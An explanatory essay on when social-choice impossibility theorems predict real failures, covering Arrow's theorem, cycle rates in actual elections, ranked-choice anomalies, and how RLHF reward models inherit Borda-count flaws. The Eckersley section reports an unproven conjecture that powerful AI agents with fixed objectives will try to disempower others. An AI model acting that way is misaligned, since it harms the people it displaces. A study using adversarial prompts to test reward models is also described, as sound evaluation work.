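# When Do Axiomatic Impossibility Results Predict Real Failures of Machine Learning Systems?

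## What does an impossibility theorem say, and when has it predicted a failure?

An axiomatic impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no method can have every property on a given list. Most such theorems come from social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. In this field, an axiom is a property that a method must have on every input in a stated set, called the domain. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) point out in *What's in an axiom?* that logicians use the word for something obviously true, while social choice theorists use it for something obviously desirable, and that somebody has to argue for the desirability before the mathematics begins.

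The same problems arise in machine learning. Developers pool the judgments of many human raters to train language models, rank models by their results on many tests, give risk scores to people from different groups, and divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. For each of these tasks, there is a proof that no method can satisfy every axiom on a certain reasonable-looking list, and critics have cited these proofs as reasons to expect failures. Only evidence from real systems can show whether those failures occurred.

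A small example shows how an impossibility proof works. Two people must choose between options A and B. We want a rule that always names a single winner, treats the people alike (swapping their ballots changes nothing), and treats the options alike (swapping A and B on every ballot swaps the winner). Suppose person 1 votes for A, person 2 votes for B, and the rule picks A. If we swap A and B on both ballots, the winner must become B. But swapping the two people's ballots produces the same new ballots, so the winner must stay A. Picking B at the start leads to the same contradiction, so no such rule exists.

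Endriss and Schmidtlein use this small theorem as a case study. The conflict arises in two of the four possible pairs of ballots, and a coin toss resolves it.

### Arrow's theorem

The most famous result of this kind grew out of a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank three options:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Three voters each rank A, B and C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore puts A above B, B above C and C above A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it gives no overall ranking even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

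Kenneth Arrow, who did the work as a graduate student, asked whether some cleverer rule would escape. He considered any procedure that takes a profile (one ranking per person, ties allowed) and returns a result for the group. In the modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every logically possible profile.
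- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking has x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if everyone compares x and y in the same way in two profiles, the group ranking of x and y is the same in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

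Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no procedure satisfies all five. (The case of one person is trivial, as *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) notes.)

Arrow's original proof, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), uses two people and three options. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and the rule ranks x above y. By IIA, it must do so whenever they disagree this way, wherever they rank z. Now let person 1 rank x, y, z and person 2 rank y, z, x. The group ranks x above y, since person 1 prevails on that pair, and y above z, since both people agree. The group ranking must be transitive, so it also places x above z, even though person 2 prefers z to x. By IIA, person 1 then prevails whenever they disagree this way about x and z. Arrow repeats the step with other profiles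 until person 1 prevails on every pair and is therefore a dictator.

So the rule must never side with either of them, and has to declare a tie on every pair about which they disagree. That breaks down too. Let person 1 rank x, y, z and person 2 rank z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the group does. They disagree about y and z, which tie. It follows that x stands above z. Yet they also disagree about x and z, which therefore ought to tie. Arrow adds that the result holds for any number of people. (In 1950 he did not assume Pareto directly. He derived it from two other conditions: that raising an option in someone's ranking never hurts it, and that no comparison has a result fixed in advance.)

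Every actual rule violates at least one of the conditions, and which one depends on the rule. Majority voting does not always produce a ranking. The Borda count violates IIA. It gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, D and two voters rank B, A, C, D. B has 8 points and A has 7. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 6 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about A against B.

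The name IIA is used for two properties, and the difference matters for later cases, although the Borda count fails both. Arrow motivated IIA with a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that deleting the name from the ballots should not change the choice among the survivors. This example illustrates a different property from his formal condition, because an option disappears while all preferences stay the same. Scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether Arrow confused the two.

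### Three kinds of statement

"The Borda count violates IIA" is an observation about one method, not an impossibility theorem, and a single example proves it. Someone who cares about IIA can switch to another method. Arrow's theorem shows that no switch will satisfy all of its conditions at once. Moving from Borda to majority voting, for example, restores IIA but allows cycles again.

A characterisation theorem shows that exactly one method satisfies a list of axioms. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option when one voter moves towards it. People tend to cite such a theorem as a recommendation of the method, but it can equally serve as an objection to the axioms if the method turns out badly. Adding any axiom that the method violates produces an impossibility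 theorem. Majority rule sometimes ends in a tie, for example, so no rule can meet May's conditions and also pick a single winner every time, as with the two people and their coin.

The three call for different remedies, so it helps to know which one a criticism of a machine learning system rests on. Often the critic has shown that one popular method breaks one axiom, and a better method was already available.

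### From a theorem to a prediction

Even a genuine impossibility theorem establishes only that an axiom fails somewhere in the domain. It does not establish how often the axiom fails, how badly, or who is harmed. Arrow wrote of majority voting that "the paradox need not occur", though some patterns of preference produce it. He still called majority voting unsatisfactory unless those patterns could be excluded in advance. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee, but someone who has to run an election or a training pipeline may be content with a low enough failure rate.

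Three voters can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these, just under 6 percent, produce a Condorcet cycle. With four options and an odd number of voters (three or more), figures that Endriss and Schmidtlein cite imply that at least one profile in nine has no option that beats all the others. These figures give every possible profile equal weight, but real preferences have structure. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three bears vote on their porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, Baby wants it warm, and warm beats both alternatives. Only election records can show how closely real electorates fit this pattern.

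The form of the input also matters. Arrow's voters submit only rankings. If an odd number of voters, at least three, grade the options instead, then ranking the options by median grade satisfies restated versions of all five conditions. However, a grade such as "good" must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If people's thresholds for a grade may differ widely, a similar impossibility result holds.

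Five checks, then, stand between a theorem and a prediction about a working system.

1. Does the violation occur on inputs that the system really meets? A proof may depend on profiles that never arise. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a rule need not be ready for someone who wants less.

2. Is it large? Arrow's own example against the Borda count has two voters who rank x, y, z, w and one who ranks z, w, x, y. Here x wins by two points. Delete y, which every voter places below x, and x and z tie. That is a real violation, and a modest one. A last-placed option jumping to first would be another matter.

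3. Does the axiom stand for something people lose by? The Encyclopedia imagines a committee of three on which a man called Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Under majority voting Zelig is on the winning side every time, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, and no one is worse off for it. IIA is open to doubt on similar grounds. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have required the group's ranking of Gore against Bush to ignore everything voters thought about Nader, who was on the ballot. Gerry Mackie has argued that Nader was, in the ordinary sense, perfectly relevant.

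4. Does anyone, or any training process, seek out the inputs where the axiom fails? The voter who dropped B to last place may have done it on purpose. When critics raised this against Borda, he is supposed to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. A violation that is rare by accident can become routine once somebody profits from it, and an algorithm that adjusts a model to raise its score can find such inputs without anyone intending it.

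5. Did the theorem come before the failure? There are a great many impossibility theorems, and with hindsight one can match some theorem to almost any mishap.

Four verdicts are possible. A theorem foreshadowed a failure if it came first and the failure then arose by the mechanism in the proof. It explained a failure afterwards if people encountered the problem independently and the theorem then showed why their fixes kept failing. It had no practical effect if somebody examined the relevant inputs and found the violation absent, tiny or harmless. Otherwise the case is untested.

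Untested cases are probably common, partly because some violations are hard to see. Endriss and Schmidtlein classify axioms by how many profiles one may have to inspect to catch a rule breaking them. One profile is enough for Pareto efficiency, since the violation is visible when everybody preferred x to y and y won. Catching a rule that treats voters unequally takes two. IIA also relates two profiles, so a single ordinary output can't show a violation, and someone has to rerun the system with a changed input and compare the results. Confirming that a suspected dictatorship is one can require checking every possible profile.

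### How much weight such theorems deserve

Social choice theorists disagree about how much to conclude from impossibility theorems. In *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* (1976), Charles Plott treated an axiom as a minimal expectation about how a system performs. When a theorem shows that such expectations conflict, he wrote, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly" (quoted in Endriss and Schmidtlein). William Riker went further in 1982, concluding from Arrow's theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion.

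Mongin (2003), by contrast, closes *L'axiomatisation et les théories économiques* with an objection to the very notion of axiomatisation in normative economics. Endriss and Schmidtlein take from it a warning against over-interpreting technical results. Mongin argues, among other things, that axioms and voting rules are formally the same sort of thing, since each is a condition on the function that turns preferences into outcomes. Nothing in the mathematics makes one the principle and the other its consequence, so all the moral weight comes from the meaning people give the axioms.

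Plott and Mongin can both be right, because they are talking about different steps. Anyone who believed that a voting rule could meet all five of Arrow's conditions must drop that belief, and needs no data to do so. Expecting noticeable harm from the rule in use is a second step, which Riker took but the theorem does not justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most of the field has since moved away from such readings and studies the trade-offs among imperfect procedures, an approach that Amartya Sen promoted as "possibilist".

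William Thomson suggests replacing a theorem's axioms with weaker ones to see whether the impossibility persists. This is useful, but it measures logical strength, which is a poor guide to how much an impossibility matters in practice. Endriss and Schmidtlein define the strength of an axiom as the share of all conceivable rules that it excludes. With three voters and two options, the requirement to treat the options alike excludes well over 90 percent of rules, yet hardly anyone would want the excluded ones. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) raise a similar worry about axioms in decision theory. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, they ask how someone who only wants to predict behaviour can benefit from theorems that are "no more than equivalence results", and they propose several ways.

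### An argument against utility functions

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues from impossibility theorems that AI systems which make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, meaning an objective that ranks all possible outcomes in one complete order.

Eckersley's argument relies on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and mainly on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Eckersley did not base it on Arrow's theorem, whose assumptions he thought might not apply to AI systems. He listed among them the need to give voters no reason to lie, but Arrow's theorem has no such condition and does not address strategic voting. The simplest of Arrhenius's theorems has the same structure as a Condorcet cycle. It starts with a group of equally and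 extremely happy people, so well off that no population with lives barely worth living is better. Making them happier still and adding a great many people with lives barely worth living is surely no worse. If the newcomers are numerous enough, a modest aversion to inequality makes it at least as good to then give everyone the same welfare, slightly above that of the newcomers. Raising everyone's welfare slightly is clearly better again. The result is a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and it is therefore better than the original happy group, which contradicts the starting point.

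Any complete ordering of populations must violate at least one of the four principles. Eckersley argued that learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the network still ends up with a complete ordering. He thought it would be irresponsible to pick a principle to sacrifice while people disagree so widely about which one it should be. He proposed an objective that is sometimes uncertain, either leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or giving only a probability that one is better.

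Eckersley also proved how much uncertainty this requires. If some pairs stay unranked, at least two of the principles in a cycle must have no definite verdict, because if only one pair were unranked, the other comparisons would chain together and rank it. With probabilities, every complete ordering violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the principles' chances of being violated add up to at least one. In a cycle of four principles, at least one therefore has a chance of at least a quarter of being violated.

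The mathematics is sound, but the practical conclusion goes well beyond it. Eckersley said that the tensions behind the theorems already arise in decisions involving autonomous weapons, criminal risk scores and tools that allocate doctors' time. But he named no deployed system that made a terrible choice because its objective was a complete ordering, and systems like his examples seldom choose between a small happy population and an enormous miserable one.

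The fourth check is more favourable to Eckersley, because a powerful optimiser might well push the world towards the extreme cases where the principles conflict. His example is an objective that adds total and average wellbeing with fixed weights. It could look sensible for today's population, but the average would count for almost nothing once technology allowed a far larger one.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with fully certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, except against those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither conjecture. Even with uncertain objectives, a system that cannot rank two options must still do something, even if it only waits, and Eckersley conceded that his probabilistic rules would sometimes break the principles, "at least by inaction".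 The argument has not been tested on real systems.

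## How often do voting paradoxes occur in real elections?

Researchers have compared voting theory with election records for decades, so elections are a good place to study how often a violation that must exist somewhere occurs in practice. Arrow's theorem alone guarantees only that a rule for three options that satisfies Pareto and IIA and has no dictator will fail to produce a ranking on at least one profile. If n voters each pick one of the six strict rankings at random, any single profile has probability 1/6ⁿ, or about one in 60 million for ten voters. But Mossel (2012) proved that, under the same random voting, the chance of a paradox stays above a fixed level however many people vote, unless the rule nearly always follows one voter or nearly always ranks some pair the same way.

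### If voters chose their rankings at random

Social choice theorists call this way of drawing voters impartial culture. Each voter picks a ranking independently, and every ranking is equally likely. With three options and a very large electorate, majority voting then produces a cycle in about 8.8 percent of elections. To see why, consider how A compares with B and C. A random ranking puts A above both a third of the time, below both a third of the time, and between them otherwise, so A's margins over B and over C have a correlation of 1/3. In a large electorate both margins follow a bell curve, and the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304. A therefore beats both rivals in 30.4 percent of elections. B and C each have the same chance, so 91.2 percent of elections have an overall winner and the rest are cycles.

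The figure rises quickly as options are added, because six options contain twenty triples and a cycle in any of them prevents a consistent ranking. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) simulated 10,000 elections for each setting. With 10,000 voters, majority voting failed to give a consistent ranking in 9 percent of elections with three options, 27 percent with four, 49 percent with five and 69 percent with six. Exact ties can also prevent a consistent ranking, which raises these numbers slightly. If real voters behaved like the simulated ones, most elections with six parties would contain a cycle.

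### Why real voters produce fewer cycles

Impartial culture ignores what voters have in common. *The Probability of Violating Arrow's Conditions*, simulation code for a project by Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman, includes preference shares from American election surveys. In 1968, 76 percent of respondents held one of two rankings, both with the independent candidate last. Under impartial culture, the expected share would be 33 percent.

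The best-known kind of shared structure is a left-right order. Preferences are single-peaked, like those of the three bears, if each voter likes options less the further they lie to either side of the voter's favourite. By Black's theorem, majority voting then never cycles, and the proof is simple. Suppose an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourites, and M is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone with a favourite further right prefer M to any option on its left, and together they form a majority. The same argument works for options on the right, so M beats every other option. If M is removed, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so a second option beats all the rest. Repeating this step gives a complete ranking.

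With three options, the condition means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Condorcet's three voters violate it, since each option comes last on somebody's ballot. Any large electorate will violate it too, because every possible ranking will have at least one supporter. The practical question is how many voters rank the middle option last.

A cycle can be unlikely even when the margins between parties are narrow. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined a survey of 938 people after the 2017 Dutch election. The centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, the green party, by only 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle. The ranking that would help reverse both is GroenLinks, then VVD, then D66, which puts the party in the middle of the spectrum last. About 5 percent of respondents held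 this ranking. To produce the cycle, a new sample would need 16 extra people, nearly all with this ranking.

### Counting cycles

For a long time the evidence was thin. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the only 47 empirical studies and found the question still unsettled. Cycles had certainly occurred, mostly when there were many candidates, and in a few cases someone seems to have caused one deliberately. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll of Danes' preferences for prime minister. Collecting such cases tells us little about how often cycles occur, because researchers are more likely to report a cycle than its absence.

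Barbaro and Kurella avoided this problem by using all 253 usable elections, from 59 countries, in a large international survey programme. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10, which gave each person's ranking. All 212 parliamentary elections had an overall winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, where there was a cycle that disappeared once the sample was reweighted to match how people had voted. Including cycles further down the ranking, Barbaro and Kurella found five among 8,099 triples of options, compared with about 700 expected under impartial culture.

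These are survey answers, and if a respondent did not rate a party, the method places it at the bottom of their ranking. The result held under other ways of handling missing ratings, and only an enormous error could change 5 to 700.

### Ranked-choice elections in the United States

Researchers can also check actual ballots for other anomalies. In American ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of those ballots goes to the next remaining candidate it ranks. This repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots still being counted. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) collects 182 such elections, all of which went beyond the first round.

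| Anomaly | Meaning | Elections out of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet failure | A candidate who beats every rival head to head loses | 2 |
| Spoiler effect | Removing one or more losers changes the winner | 3 |
| Upward monotonicity paradox | Ranking the winner higher on some ballots would make the winner lose | 3 |
| Downward monotonicity paradox | Ranking a loser lower on some ballots would make that loser win | 2 |
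| Truncation paradox | Some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates, or by staying home | 1 |
| Compromise failure | Some voters would have done better by moving another candidate to the top | 7 |
| No majority | The winner ends with less than half of all ballots cast | 95 |

Excluding the last row, which mostly reflects ballots whose ranked candidates had all been eliminated, only eight elections showed a paradox. The computer search could have missed some monotonicity paradoxes. On the other hand, the sample excludes the many elections that a candidate won in the first round, where none of these paradoxes can occur.

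In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Bob Kiss beat Kurt Wright in the final round. Andy Montroll, who had already been eliminated, would have beaten Kiss head to head by 4,067 votes to 3,477, and Wright by a wider margin. The city then repealed ranked-choice voting. Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 also eliminated a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head. Nick Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. Yet voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558, and Begich to Palin by a wider margin. If 5,400 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich, their second choice, would have beaten Peltola.

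Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters could exploit such paradoxes, which are hard to foresee. When the same three Alaskan candidates met again in November, Palin's and Begich's supporters hardly changed their behaviour, and no paradox appeared. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) objects that paradoxes can occur without anyone trying to exploit them, because support shifts during any campaign and an ordinary shift can be enough to trigger one.

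Burlington and Alaska each had a candidate who beat all the others head-to-head. A rule that looks for such a candidate would have elected Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska, so neither election is really an example of Arrow's theorem. The third spoiler election, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, had a Condorcet cycle, in which voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon to Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah to Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Whichever of them wins, a majority prefers another candidate, and under any rule that decides two-candidate races by majority, that candidate would win if the third were removed. This problem, which no change of voting rule can cure, occurred in one election out of 182.

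### Frequency and size are different measurements

Simulations that test the formal version of IIA give very different results. The test keeps every voter's comparison of A with B fixed, redraws the rest of each ballot, and checks whether the group's ranking of the two changes. Dougherty and Heckelman (2020), in *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions*, ran such simulations for three options and found that majority voting was the least likely to violate any of Arrow's conditions. They also proved that several rules, including plurality and ranked-choice voting, fail the IIA test on every profile. Pandit and Cutrone searched more thoroughly, redrawing 500 profiles for each pair. Under impartial culture with at least 100 voters, the twelve rules they tested besides majority voting all failed in almost every election.

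A failure rate near 100 percent is compatible with three spoilers in 182 elections because the simulation counts a failure whenever some other set of ballots could reverse the order of some pair of candidates. This is almost always possible in a large electorate, whether or not the actual result depended on a losing candidate.

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured the size of violations instead. Their score for IIA deletes each candidate in turn, reruns the count, and compares the new order of the others with the old one. For a rule f, a profile P and m candidates, it is

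σ_IIA(f, P) = 1 − (pairs whose order changes, summed over all deletions) / (m × (m−1)(m−2)/2).

A σ_IIA of 1 means that no deletion changes the order, and 0 means that every deletion reverses it completely. A second score, σ_U, extends the Pareto condition using M, the share of voters who agree with the result on the pair where agreement is lowest. The score is 1 if M is at least half and M/(1−M) otherwise, so it reaches 0 when the rule overrides a unanimous preference. In these terms, Arrow's theorem is that only a dictatorship has σ_IIA = 1 and σ_U above 0 on every profile.

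In the 2022 council election in Renfrewshire Ward 2, Scotland, which had five candidates, the Borda count scored 0.93 on the first measure, with 2 of a possible 30 pairs changed. Single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of ranked-choice voting that Scotland uses, scored 0.73, with 8 pairs changed. Borda also respected every majority preference, while single transferable vote put one pair in an order that only about 31 percent of voters shared. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, Borda most often scored best on both measures. The comparison is a little unfair to single transferable vote, which is meant to fill several seats rather than rank every candidate. Still, Borda's ranking is fairly stable when a candidate is removed from a real election, even though the rule fails IIA in practically every simulated one.

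### Riker and Mackie

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker attacked the idea of a popular will. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) separates Riker's argument into two steps. First, different voting rules can turn the same preferences into different results, and we have no independent way to tell which result is correct, so there is no single "will of the people" for an election to reveal. Second, even if everyone agreed on a rule, people could manipulate the outcome by controlling the agenda or voting insincerely, so we could never know whether a result reflected sincere preferences. Riker called election results meaningless in this sense, but he still valued elections because they let voters remove bad officials.

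Riker supported this with episodes from American history in which, he believed, politicians had exploited cycles. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie examined these and every other published claim of a cycle he could find. The claims range from Riker's account of the Constitutional Convention to another scholar's argument about the Revenue Act of 1932, when the House of Representatives had to choose among a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax. Mackie concluded that almost all the claims were wrong and that none was troubling for democracy. His general explanation, in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, was that people's preferences are at least mildly correlated, so reasonable voting rules tend to pick the same outcome.

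The later counts support Mackie on cycles, but the evidence on agreement between rules is mixed. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda winner was also the majority winner in 93.4 percent of their elections. But under proportional representation, the party that beat all others head to head became the largest party only 61 percent of the time. In 2010, D66 beat every other party head to head but won only 7 percent of the vote. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes although, according to the survey, he would have lost to each rival one on one. Riker was therefore right that the choice of rule can matter a great deal, even without a cycle. That is a reason to compare rules carefully, but it doesn't make their results meaningless.

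Ingham (2013) notes that Mackie replies to Riker mainly by disputing the premise that paradoxes are frequent and unavoidable. This does not refute Riker's second step, because a particular vote could have been manipulated even if cycles are rare among sincere preferences. However, Dowding points out that Riker sometimes inferred "we can never be sure" from "we cannot always be sure", which does not follow.

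Riker also relied on theorems by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield, which show that when policies vary along two or more dimensions, majority cycles can run through the whole space of possible policies. Whoever decides what gets voted on next then has enormous power over the outcome. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles, even though most of their electorates needed two or three dimensions to describe. But their voters were judging a handful of existing parties, while the theorems concern a setting where someone can always propose another option.

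### When anyone can add an option

Machine learning is often closer to that setting than to a national election. A new party needs members, money and a place on the ballot, whereas a language model can write any number of different answers to the same question, and a developer can release dozens of slightly different models. The rate of cycles therefore has to be measured from the comparisons themselves. The near-zero rate among at most nine parties doesn't apply because there can be many more options, and the 69 percent for six options under impartial culture doesn't apply because the people who compare answers presumably agree on a lot.

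Rankings with more options are not necessarily less stable. In the Scottish data, elections with more candidates tended to have higher IIA scores, since each deletion disturbs a smaller part of the order. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) reports a similar test on policy proposals that people had compared online, removing one proposal at a time. The other proposals moved by no more than five places 98.6 percent of the time in France and 93.4 percent in Brazil. A move of five places may still matter, depending on how the ranking is used.

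All these tests delete options that were on the list for ordinary reasons, so they don't cover options added in order to change the result. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. A wins under the Borda count, by 60 points to 40. If someone then adds C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it, A gets two points from each of the 60, making 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, making 140, and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

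*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested how well voting rules withstand near-copies of candidates, using data that included Scottish elections. Borda and plurality did much worse than ranked-choice voting and ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head majorities from the largest down and skips any that would complete a cycle. Borda's good scores on the deletion test also come from Scottish elections, but Scotland doesn't use a Borda count, so no party had a reason to nominate extra candidates to exploit one.

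## Do voting paradoxes harm language models trained on human preferences?

Most chatbots learn partly from people's comparisons of answers, and the standard way of pooling those comparisons is a version of the Borda count. Borda's weakness to near-copies and its disagreements with majority voting could therefore carry over to language models. Researchers have proved much more about what can go wrong than they have measured.

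### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. To connect scores with choices, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which the website Chatbot Arena also uses to rank whole models. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

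P(a beats b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

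The formula describes one person whose choices are a bit random, so it can't represent two groups who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they had. The paper proves that under hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count.

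Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In its simplest form, annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and any answer can have any score. At the best fit, a tiny change to one answer's score cannot improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative for answer a to zero gives

Σ_b predicted P(a beats b) = Σ_b actual share of people who prefer a to b.

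Each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual average. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by actual average win rate, which is a rescaled Borda count.

Suppose 55 of 100 people rank A, B, C and the other 45 rank B, C, A. A beats both rivals by 55 to 45. Yet A gets only 110 Borda points, against 145 for B and 45 for C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, and they imply these win rates:

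| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all three rates, and the lopsided vote between B and C raises B's score above A's. If we delete C, only the vote between A and B is left, and A wins it 55 to 45. C comes directly below B on every ballot, like the inferior copy in the earlier election example.

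The result also depends on how often C appears. If annotators compare random pairs of a language model's answers, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of those answers.

A beats every other answer, so there is no cycle and Arrow's theorem plays no part. The failure comes from the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects instead reduce each pair of answers to a majority verdict before fitting the scores. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first. How developers prepare the data can therefore determine whether a chatbot has Borda's faults.

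It isn't obvious that B is the wrong choice, either. In a similar example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, which the paper calls counterintuitive because most people put blue first. But two of the five put blue last, and nobody puts red last. Critics usually call such compromises bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may sound like a "safe average" partly because of this statistical effect. That is plausible, but deliberate safety training could produce the same tone, and nobody can separate the two causes by reading the answers.

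### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer users, a minority, badly need that information. RLHF would train the assistant to mention the grant less often, which would greatly harm this minority and only slightly benefit everyone else.

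They also proved that no method can always tell from comparisons alone which answer does the most good on average. Suppose 80 people prefer answer X and 20 prefer answer Y. If they all feel equally strongly, X is better on average. If the 20 feel ten times as strongly as the rest, Y is better. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method that relies only on comparisons can be right about both.

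This is an impossibility theorem in the full sense. Switching to another voting rule does not help, but collecting more information does. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population if those preferences have a fairly simple structure.

Gölz and colleagues (2025), whose theorems Halpern and colleagues survey, studied how much the missing information can reduce average benefit. They measured this by distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the answers a method selects, in the worst case that fits the data. They assumed that benefits run from 0 to 1 and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness η. When η is high, annotators nearly always pick the answer they like more. As η grows, the distortion of RLHF without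 any penalty for changing the original model grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. These are worst-case results, and distortion could be far lower on an ordinary set of prompts.

### A test with two sets of instructions

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on real data, using comparisons Anthropic published in 2022. For half of the comparisons, annotators were told to pick the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model fit to both halves is trained without the instruction that applied to each pair.

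The team trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then took prompts other researchers had written to trick chatbots into harmful behaviour, paired a safe and a harmful answer to each, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher. They also checked how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
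|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the team trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where the two sets of labels disagree. They ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range. Without that last step, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 percent of the time.

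Mixing the labels clearly left a reward model with a serious weakness, and the cautious version shows that conflict between the labels explains part of it. The evidence for Borda in particular is weaker, because 25.1 percent is close to the midpoint of 52.4 and 3.7, roughly what one would expect from almost any way of averaging two conflicting instructions. The experiment also tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a record of the instructions can train two reward models and combine them deliberately.

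### When everyone prefers the other answer

If each answer could have its own score, a Bradley-Terry reward model would never contradict a unanimous preference, because the Borda count never does. But a real reward model computes scores from features of the text, which can force it to contradict one. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a simple example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, with three answers that differ in a single feature. If that feature is length, a linear reward multiplies length by a constant, so it ranks either the longest or the shortest answer first. If everybody likes the medium one best, a linear reward cannot agree with them.

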